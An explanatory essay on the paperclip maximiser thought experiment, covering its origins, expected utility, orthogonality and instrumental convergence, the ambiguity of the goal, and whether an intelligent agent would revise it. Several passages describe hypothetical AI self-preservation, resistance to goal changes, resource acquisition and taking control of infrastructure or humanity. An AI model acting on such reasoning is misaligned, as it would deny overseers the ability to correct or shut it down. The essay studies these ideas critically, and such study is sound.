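# The paperclip maximiser: whether its objective is coherent, and whether changing its goal can serve that goal

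## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what are its goal and subgoals?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It cares about people, money and its own survival only so far as they affect how many paperclips there will be. The example comes from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, where it is used to distinguish how capable an agent is from what it is trying to achieve. Philosophers and decision theorists also use it as an unusually simple test case, and they disagree about whether the goal makes sense and whether an agent that had it could ever have good reason to change it.

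### Where the example comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example its best-known early form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One difference is that it need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom imagines a machine that serves humanity with no desire to liberate itself, and another whose sole goal is something "completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. He says the paperclip machine would resist with all its might any attempt to alter its goal.

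Later in the paper, Bostrom warns of a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system. The resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom concludes that designers must choose a superintelligence's top-level goal with great care, and he recommends friendliness towards humans and probably many other sentient creatures.

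Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentioned a paperclip-making intelligence on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. It is unclear who thought of it first. The two men also drew different lessons from it. According to an entry in the LessWrong wiki, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose builders gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks random to humans. How the machine got its goal matters a good deal to anyone trying to build a safe one, but less to the philosophical disputes, which begin once the agent has its goal.

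### Utility, expected utility and subgoals

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* turns the image into a decision rule. The rule needs a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent need not reason perfectly, as long as it prefers, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Small examples can assume that all paperclips last equally long, so that each adds one unit of utility.

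Suppose the agent must choose between two production plans. The safe plan yields 50 paperclips for certain. The risky plan has a 60% chance of yielding 100 and a 40% chance of yielding none. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The safe plan has an expected utility of 50 and the risky plan has 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the paperclip maximiser chooses the risky plan. By its own standard, this choice is correct even if it ends up with no paperclips.

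This result depends on the utility function being linear, as Yudkowsky's is, meaning that the hundredth paperclip adds as much utility as the first. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips also prefers more paperclips to fewer when the outcomes are certain. But it would choose the safe plan, which scores about 7.07, over the risky plan, which scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. So even if an agent cares only about having more paperclips, we can't predict how it will gamble without specifying its utility function.

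A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is a goal that an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Suppose the risky plan fails if a wire-bending machine jams. Repairing the machine would use up the wire for 10 paperclips but raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%. With the repair, the plan scores 0.8 × 90 = 72, against 60 without it, so the agent now has the subgoal of repairing the machine. It values the repair only for the 12 expected paperclips this adds.

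### Two theses about goals and intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses agents of this kind more systematically. Bostrom finds it easy to imagine an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi for ever, or maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone (the region of space and time that its actions could affect). He then argues for two theses.

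The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal could belong to an agent at almost any level of intelligence. The name comes from Bostrom's picture of intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, where an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He takes no stand on whether a paperclip maximiser would be rational in a richer sense that includes having sensible ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not be capable of very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

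The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Bostrom does think, though, that a goal as simple as paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values. An agent that turns a planet into paperclips loses nothing by its own standard, because it places no final value on life, love or variety. Many readers will still feel that it is being stupid. The *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* entry anticipates this reaction and grants that the same act would be stupid for humans, who would be sacrificing all three.

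The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such subgoals. A paperclip maximiser would try to stay in existence, since it can bring about more paperclips if it is still around (self-preservation). It would also try to keep its goal unchanged (goal-content integrity, or goal preservation), reason better (cognitive enhancement), find more efficient ways of turning matter into paperclips (technological perfection), and get more matter and energy (resource acquisition).

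Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goal, because it is more likely to act to achieve that goal in future if it still has the goal then.

Bostrom regards this subgoal as in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies may lose little when one copy stops running, as long as something with the same goal continues. In 2003 he had used the same reasoning to argue, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that starts out with friendliness as its top goal will not deliberately give up its friendliness.

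In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the convergence thesis conflates the claim that certain subgoals would help many agents achieve their goals with the claim that many agents will in fact pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The objection applies much less to the paperclip maximiser, which by stipulation has one final goal and nothing to weigh against it. If robbing a bank would lead to more paperclips, all things considered, it robs the bank. The maximiser is therefore a clean test case for arguments about goals, but a doubtful guide to agents that care about several things at once.

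An agent may keep acquiring resources even if its goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips rather than as many as possible. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32. Once it has made them, it might be 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another round of tests, with the chance to replace a faulty paperclip, would raise that to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009 if success counts as 1. A further round might add 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly, but if testing sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other action scores higher, it will keep testing and acquiring resources to test with.

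Bostrom's 2014 book makes the same point about a target of one million. The Productivity Readers blog's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote the exceptions he allows, which are an agent with a special kind of motivation system, or one whose final goal penalises strategies with excessively wide-ranging effects. Bostrom calls the general pattern, in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at human expense, "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter. Strictly speaking, an agent with a target of 32 is not a paperclip maximiser, because a thirty-third paperclip adds nothing to its utility, though its effects on people might be much the same.

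### Changing a final goal and revising a subgoal

"Changing its goal" can mean several things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. Let P be the number of paperclips, and suppose the agent starts with the utility function U = P and a spool with enough wire to make 500 paperclips.

| Change to the final goal | Utility function afterwards | What the agent does with the spool |
|---|---|---|
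| Dropping it | U = 0 whatever happens | It has no reason to prefer one use to another |
| Replacing it | U = number of staples | It makes staples |
| Adding weight to a further goal | U = P + 1,000 for each promise kept | It hands the spool over if it promised to; otherwise it makes paperclips |
| Rereading it | U = P, but different objects count as paperclips | It bends the wire into whatever now counts |

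Bostrom's 2012 paper gives possible examples of some of these. An agent might discard part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth, which is a partial case of dropping. An agent that needs others to trust it might add honouring its commitments as a further final goal. Rereading can happen when an agent revises its ontology, its inventory of the kinds of thing that exist, and has to translate its old goal into the new terms. An agent whose goal mentions solid objects would have to do this if it came to describe the world as particles and fields. An agent can also learn more about the world without changing its goal. If a paperclip maximiser finds 200 paperclips in a crate that it did not know about, its estimate of P goes up but its goal stays the same.

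Revising a subgoal is also different from changing a final goal. Suppose the agent inspects the wire-bending machine and finds that it was sound all along, so the chance of success was already 80%. Running the plan without the repair now scores 80, and repairing first still scores 72. The agent drops the subgoal of repairing the machine, but its utility function is unchanged. Bostrom restricts his argument for goal preservation to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in the light of new information. A paperclip maximiser that stopped making paperclips for a century to build spacecraft might still have the same final goal, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour alone whether that goal had changed.

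### What is in dispute

The question whether a paperclip maximiser is coherent covers at least three different worries.

Some critics doubt that "as many paperclips as possible" has a definite meaning. Published descriptions of the goal differ. Bostrom's 2003 agent manufactures paperclips, his 2012 agent maximises the total number in its future lightcone, and Yudkowsky's also counts how long each one lasts. Ten paperclips that each last a year are better than one that lasts twenty years if only the number counts, but worse if duration counts too. The critics' doubt about what makes something a paperclip is harder to resolve.

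Consistency is a separate matter. An agent's preferences are inconsistent if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that ranks every outcome by a single number cannot have these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. So once the goal is definite enough to give each outcome a number, little more is needed for this kind of consistency. This consistency is little reason to favour a goal, since a preference for more dust over less would also be consistent.

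Another question is whether a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal, or would recognise that it isn't worth pursuing. It could if the orthogonality thesis is true. Someone who rejects the thesis may accept that the objective is definite and the preferences are consistent, but still think that great intelligence brings some ability to tell which ends are worth pursuing.

The other main dispute takes the goal as given and is about whether the agent can serve that goal by changing it. Yudkowsky holds that a self-modifying paperclip maximiser does not change its utility function, because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. In 2003 Bostrom made the slightly weaker claim that deliberately changing one's own top goal will "generally" be irrational. Both claims rest on a prediction about how the change would affect the number of paperclips. If an agent that chooses by expected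 paperclips predicted that the change would produce more of them, it would seem to have a reason to make it, and by 2012 Bostrom accepted that agents may sometimes intentionally alter their own final goals. It is much less clear whether the agent would still be pursuing its old goal after the change, or whether giving up the goal would be irrational if doing so produced no extra paperclips.

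## Does "as many paperclips as possible" name a definite objective?

Of the worries about the paperclip maximiser's coherence, inconsistency is the easiest to answer. The usual test comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set out conditions, or axioms, on how an agent ranks gambles. A common modern statement has four:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
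- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: its preference between X and Y stays the same if it mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third option.

An agent meets all four axioms exactly when its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The paperclip maximiser generally meets them. Completeness and transitivity hold because it ranks outcomes by a number. Continuity requires some gamble between a better and a worse outcome to be exactly as good as a given outcome in between, and the maximiser values a 50% chance of 100 clips, with none otherwise, the same as a certain 50. Independence requires its preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same alternative. It prefers 60 clips to 50,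 and it still does if a coin toss might replace either with 10, because the expected totals are then 35 and 30. Continuity can fail when a gamble has no upper limit on the number of clips, but putting a ceiling on utility prevents this.

### What consistency leaves open

We learn almost nothing about what an agent wants from the fact that it passes the test. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) retells his example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A machine that makes one paperclip and then smashes it also perfectly maximises a function built this way.

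Grace accepts the construction but thinks people infer too much from it. An agent's actual internal preferences can conflict even when an observer could make sense of its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. If it really wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

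Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences consistent to still want much the same things as before. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a wish to ride dolphins. If she is right, pressure towards consistency would make a muddled paperclip maker efficient without giving it a better goal. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she points out that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles.

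The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent must lose out if it fails to maximise expected utility. An agent might prefer 100 paperclips to 99 but be unable to rank either against 100 staples. Such an agent violates completeness, and it could swap 100 paperclips for the staples and then the staples for 99 paperclips, losing a paperclip for nothing. But it can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

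Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that arguments about wasteful trades assume that the agent cares about how things turn out. An agent that simply liked swapping clips in circles would lose nothing it valued by doing so.

These objections matter a good deal for predicting what real AI systems will be like, but much less for the paperclip maximiser, because its description already includes what Thornley and Byrnes say the theorems cannot supply. The maximiser ranks every outcome and cares only about how many paperclips there are. But the axioms take those outcomes as given, so they do not determine whether a particular piece of bent wire counts as a paperclip.

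### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls the goal "radically underspecified". He asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or simulated paperclips, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when used. His best question is whether objects identical to ordinary paperclips count if they can never hold paper, because the agent is turning all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, into more of them. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the agent has to leave paper and people in existence, which makes it much less of a threat.

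The answers can outweigh everything else the agent might consider. One of Petersen's cases is a clip 20 nanometres long. An ordinary paperclip is about 33 millimetres long, so shrinking it to that size divides each dimension by about 1.65 million and the volume by about 4.5 billion billion. If wire a few atoms thick could hold the shape, the steel in one ordinary clip would make that many tiny ones.

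An agent that is unsure which definition is right might average over them. Petersen describes a scheme like this from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI weights each possible utility function by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose the paperclip maximiser is 99% sure that only usable clips count and 1% sure that size doesn't matter, and that a clip adds one unit of utility on either definition. With the steel for one ordinary clip, making the ordinary clip scores 1. Making tiny clips scores 0.01 × 4.5 billion billion, or 45 million billion. The agent would therefore make tiny clips, even though it is 99% sure that they don't count.

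Alternatively, the agent could leave ordinary and tiny clips unranked. Thornley's rule would then stop it from trading clips away for nothing, but the agent would still have no reason to use the steel one way rather than the other.

Pointing to a sample doesn't settle the matter. Petersen notes that an instruction to make as many things "like this" as possible leaves open whether they must share the sample's history, or the dust on its surface. He suggests specifying the paperclip in precise technical terms instead, by giving its alloy, shape and range of sizes, each to a stated tolerance. The specification needn't mention paper or people, so it avoids the question about usefulness, but it also removes a reason to hope that the agent will be harmless.

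Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks this escape fails. Technical terms get their meaning from other terms. For example, the definition of the metre uses "light", "vacuum" and "second". All these terms depend on scientific theories, and if the theories turn out to be wrong or confused, the agent will have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

He compares this with receiving an instruction today that mentions phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. If we stick to what the writer meant, we can't carry out the instruction. We could instead try to work out what the writer would have meant had they known what we know, but that is complicated and leads to the kind of dispute that lawyers have about old constitutions.

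Totschnig concludes that no goal is ever completely well defined. He is right that any definition could need revising, but it doesn't follow that revisions would often change the count of paperclips. When the metre was given its present definition in 1983, the measured lengths of paperclips stayed the same. A new theory usually has to reproduce the measurements that the old one got right, although some terms, such as "phlogiston", turn out never to have referred to anything. The risk that a revision will change the count is greatest for an agent working at the limits of physics, where old and new theories are most likely to disagree about what it has made.

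Borderline cases such as staples and C-clamps are specific to paperclips, but a programmer would face the same general problem with "happiness", which Bostrom says must eventually be defined in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. If anything, paperclips are easier to define, because a programmer can specify an alloy and a tolerance for them, and nobody has proposed a comparable specification for happiness.

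### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent that improves its model of the world may find that its goal has no clear meaning in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent trained in classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental, or do not appear at all, it cannot rank its plans until it works out what its goal means in that model.

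In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines a starker case, in which an AI's goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it understands human beings completely, it discovers that there are no souls. Unlike the temperature agent, it has nothing obvious to translate its goal into.

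Tegmark uses such cases to raise a general challenge. Leaving quantum effects aside, he says, a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and it isn't clear from physics that time has an end. He says that, of the goals we can now program, we can be sure a goal will stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent only if it is stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy. He sees no reason to think that any goal of that kind would keep humanity alive.

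This sets the standard too high for a maximising goal. The paperclip maximiser needs only a rule that gives each arrangement of particles a score, not a single ideal arrangement, and a vast number of arrangements can score the same because they contain equally many clips. With a specification like Petersen's, the goal is close to being one of Tegmark's safe physical goals. Totschnig would deny that even those are safe, since he thinks there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and points in time. Still, the agent's old word "paperclip", unlike "soul", is sure to have something to refer to whatever physics turns out to be true, because there are objects in the desk drawer.

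An agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal that is only about its own perceptions, because its sensors deliver the same kinds of signal whatever model it uses to explain them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world outside it. In Petersen's paperclip version of the problem, a machine that is rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips.

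De Blanc proposes a repair that keeps the goal about the world. The agent keeps its old utility function and maps each state in the new model to a state, or a probability distribution over states, in the old one. It can then score a new state by the utility of what it maps to. The agent chooses the map that makes the two models match as closely as possible in the sensations they predict and the results they predict for each action.

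He tried this on a very small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end but cannot tell the middle places apart. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times and kept the best map it found:

| Place in the new model | What it corresponds to in the old model |
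|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Place 1 |
| 2 | Place 2 |
| 3 | Place 2 or place 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | Place 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Place 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent should still go to the end of the corridor, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand in old place 3, the same map would give new place 4 a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of about a half. A paperclip maximiser that translated its goal in this way might then count some objects as half a paperclip.

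De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The method can carry a goal over from one model to another in a toy case, but there is no proof that a superintelligence's old and new models of physics would match well enough for it to work. Since the map depends on the two models and not on what the agent wants, the difficulty affects any goal about the outside world.

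### When to count

Even if the agent knows exactly what counts as a paperclip, it still has to decide when to count paperclips. Suppose it has ten years and three plans. Plan A makes 100 clips at the start, each lasting two years. Plan B makes 60 clips that exist only in the last year. Plan C makes 40 clips that last all ten years. A clip-year is one paperclip existing for one year.

| Plan | Total made | Number at the end | Clip-years |
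|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 400 |

Each plan is best on one count, and the agent can't avoid choosing between the counts by going with the majority of them. A beats B on total made and clip-years, B beats C on total made and number at the end, and C beats A on number at the end and clip-years. Each count on its own ranks the plans consistently, but an agent that followed the majority would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity.

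They also lead to different behaviour. If only the total made matters, an agent with enough wire for 40 clips could make them, melt them down and make them again every day. In ten years it would have made 146,000 paperclips and never had more than 40 at once. If only the number at the end matters, the agent has no reason to make any until shortly before the end. Counting clip-years gives it a reason to start early and prevent rust. Plan C is best under Yudkowsky's definition, which counts clip-years, but it is unclear which of the three is best under Bostrom's "total number of paperclips".

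Tegmark doubts that time has a well-defined end. If he is right, an agent that cares about the number of paperclips at the end may have nothing to aim for. An agent that counts clip-years gets the same infinite total from one paperclip that lasts forever as from 40 of them, so its score gives it no reason to make more than one.

The maximiser could get finite totals by discounting the future. If each year counts 90% as much as the year before, one everlasting paperclip is worth 10 clip-years and 40 of them are worth 400. But then 11 clips that last only for the first year are worth more than one that lasts forever. Nothing in the phrase "as many paperclips as possible" implies that earlier years should count for more.

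An agent may have no best policy even if every possible future has a finite utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, to a wide range of utility functions. It requires these functions to be continuous, which means roughly that two futures must have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough. In the paper's example of what can happen without this condition, the agent ought to act at some point but always does better by acting one step later, so it can postpone action endlessly.

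These problems affect any goal of having as much or as many of something as possible. Someone who wanted as many happy people as possible would also have to say whether they meant people who ever live, people alive at the end, or years of happy life.

### What happens if there is no upper limit?

The paperclip maximiser described so far has a linear utility function with no upper limit. A well-known gamble, the St Petersburg gamble, shows why this is a problem. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss 1, the agent gets 2 paperclips. It gets 4 if it comes on toss 2, 8 on toss 3, and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of clips is

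½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. The agent would therefore give up any number of paperclips, however large, for one play of the gamble, even though half of all plays yield just two.

The agent's preferences about this gamble violate continuity. It prefers the gamble to 50 clips, and 50 clips to none, so continuity requires that some chance of playing the gamble, with no clips otherwise, be exactly as good as a certain 50. But even a one-in-a-billion chance has infinite expected utility, so no such chance exists. Expected utility also gives the agent no reason to prefer a version of the gamble that gives one extra clip whatever happens, because both versions have infinite expected utility. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips would value this gamble at a finite amount, but the same problems arise if the prizes quadruple each time.

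One might reply that the agent's lightcone contains only so much matter, which puts a limit on the number of paperclips. This helps only if the agent is certain of it. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows what can happen to an agent that keeps a very open mind. His proof makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
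- Its utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee at least any chosen amount of it.

On these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc constructs an infinite series of environments in which utility grows faster than any computer program could calculate, while the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many of these environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between policies, including the policy of doing nothing.

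De Blanc's result does not directly apply to an agent that counts paperclips in the world, because it assumes that utility depends on the agent's perceptions. He considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. If utility depends on something else, he says, whether expected utility stays finite depends on the particular function, though it may be possible to extend the argument. The St Petersburg gamble needs no assumption about perceptions, so if a paperclip maximiser gives even a small probability to an offer of this gamble being genuine, the expected number of paperclips from accepting it is not finite.

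Vann McGee, a philosopher, brought a different charge against unbounded utility in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility is open to one made up of infinitely many bets. The idea can be put in paperclips, using the same coin:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
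|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 clip if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 clips if it is on toss 2 | ¼ |
| 2 | 4 clips if it is on toss 2 | 9 clips if it is on toss 3 | ⅛ |
| 3 | 10 clips if it is on toss 3 | 21 clips if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The series continues in the same way, with each win one clip more than twice the loss in the same bet, and each new loss one clip more than the previous bet's win. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent accepts them all. If the first heads is on toss 1, it loses one clip. If it is on toss 2, the agent wins 3 and loses 4, and if it is on toss 3, the agent wins 9 and loses 10. Whichever toss first lands heads, the agent ends up one clip down.

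The agent could refuse the whole package because accepting all the bets would lose it a clip. Although this seems sensible, and nobody will ever offer it infinitely many bets, the agent would be refusing a package when it has a reason to accept every part of it. It also could not work out where to stop from any finite number of the bets.

Putting an upper limit on utility avoids these problems, and de Blanc suggests it may be the simplest solution. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves in a similar setting that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The other solutions de Blanc mentions are to use a utility function that no program can compute, or to ignore some of the possible environments.

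An agent with bounded utility can still want more paperclips. For example, its utility could be U = P / (P + 1,000), where P is the number of paperclips. Each extra paperclip raises U, but U never reaches 1. A thousand paperclips give a utility of 0.5, and a million give about 0.999. The St Petersburg gamble now has an expected utility of about 0.0095, which makes it worth between nine and ten paperclips for certain.

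The drawback is that the agent becomes extremely cautious once it can be sure of a large number of clips. A certain million clips scores 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of a trillion clips, with a 0.1% chance of none, scores just under 0.999. So the agent takes the certain million, and would do so however large the prize was. Many people will not see this as the behaviour of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The figure of 1,000 in the formula is also arbitrary. A larger figure would make the agent more willing to gamble, and the original goal gives no reason to choose one figure over another.

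Again, the fault affects any goal that puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, whether or not it involves paperclips, unlike limited goals such as winning a game of chess or making exactly 32 paperclips.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Some goals lead to contradictions because they refer to the agent's own mind or goals. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines such contradictions as one of four lines of criticism of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, along with Tegmark's physics challenge. Häggström judges the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thinks they call for some caution about predictions based on the two theses.

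Bostrom's example of an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid is the mildest kind of case. There is nothing wrong with the goal, and the agent can be very good at pursuing it until it succeeds. Bostrom also mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by certain values, such as compassion. That goal is definite enough too, and it gives the agent a reason to acquire a different goal.

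A goal can also refer to itself in a way that makes it impossible to satisfy. An example is the goal of making a paperclip today if and only if one makes no paperclips today. We can still write down a utility function for this goal, and the resulting ranking is consistent in the sense of the axioms. But every action scores 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

Another self-referring goal came up when the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an agent that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like maximising them "for the time being", until it found a goal that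 was worthier by some more fundamental measure. Such a goal isn't contradictory, but it is only as definite as its measure of worthiness.

"As many paperclips as possible" mentions neither the agent nor its goals, so two futures with the same paperclips get the same score even if the agent has its old goal in one and a new goal in the other.

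## Would a highly intelligent agent reject so arbitrary a goal?

A goal can be definite and still seem too silly for an intelligent agent to keep. An agent is means-rational if it takes suitable means to its ends, whatever they are, and ends-rational if it chooses its ends on the basis of reasons. The paperclip maximiser is stipulated to be means-rational, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't require it to be ends-rational as well. Some critics think an agent can't become extremely good at finding means without also starting to assess its ends.

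### Does a goal need a justification?

Totschnig holds that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, because an agent with general intelligence would not take its goal for granted. His argument runs as follows:

- A general intelligence understands the world broadly, including its own constitution and history.
- It therefore understands that a goal has a claim on an agent only if it serves some value or principle, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot".
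- An agent that understands this will adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognises.
- So a general intelligence will not pursue just any goal that its makers give it.

Today's self-driving cars are no counterexample, he says, since they can't learn about anything except road traffic.

Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but final goals pose a problem for it. If every goal gets its force from a higher value, the chain never ends unless some value doesn't depend on a higher one. An agent that makes paperclips to please its owner can ask why it should please its owner. A paperclip maximiser makes them for their own sake, so its chain might end at "the more paperclips the better".

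Whether the agent would reject its goal depends on where values come from. Totschnig names four main possible sources: the objective world, the agent's faculty of reason, its evolution and its subjective will. He claims that we should expect the agent to change its goal whichever is right. This is plausible for the first two, because the agent might discover that neither the world nor reason gives any value to paperclips. But if values come from its own will, and it wills paperclips, its goal is already valid. If they come from its evolution, that also supports the goal, because people built it to make paperclips. So the argument seems to need values that hold regardless of what the agent wants.

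The objection also assumes that an agent would stop pursuing a goal once it found that nothing justified it. But a maximiser that reached this conclusion would still give a future with 500 paperclips a score of 500, because the score depends only on the number of paperclips. Similarly, a person who became convinced that nothing justifies avoiding pain would still pull her hand off a hot stove.

### Can an agent be intelligent and never question its goal?

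Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely less on a theory of what goals are. They examine the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Applied to the paperclip maximiser, their reasoning is this:

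- To escape human control and turn the planet into paperclips, an agent needs general intelligence, meaning abilities like ours but much greater.
- General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, on ethical and other grounds, and to revise them.
- The orthogonality thesis is credible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.
- So the thesis gives us no reason to think that an agent this capable would stay fixed on paperclips.

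An ordinary chess program is harmless because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. The dangerous chess computer of AI-risk stories works out that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply or killed its opponents, which requires it to consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it could do this but not consider whether winning is worth it. Their example is a Go-playing superintelligence that can realise it won't win if someone turns it off, but supposedly can't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. A blunter version of the argument, familiar from online forums, is that an agent unable to question its goal would by definition lack general intelligence.

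Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could question its goal, because ethics is one of the fields in which a superintelligence, by definition, far surpasses us. The forum argument therefore rules out a superintelligence that can't question its goal, but defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't need such an agent. It is less clear how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, and Häggström thinks this may depend on its design.

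He then distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that it is. The Go player can consider whether killing all humans would have negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the number of wins is equal, the correct answer is no. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a standard of "better", and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching goals will usually look like a mistake by that standard.

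Häggström also suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He doesn't need so strong a claim. Even if skill in ethics is a separate part of general intelligence, Müller and Cannon still have to show that using it would change what the agent wants. They recognise this problem and consider an AI that knows it should have other goals but lacks the motivation to act on this. They doubt that such an AI is possible, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous. But an agent unmoved by morality may still be strongly motivated by other things, as the maximiser is by making paperclips.

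They consider one other reply their opponents could make, that no goal is better than any other and so reflection has nothing to discover. They object that people who warn about human extinction would then be unable even to discuss whether it would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical that there are objective moral truths, yet he argues about ethics almost every day.

### When would moral knowledge change what it wants?

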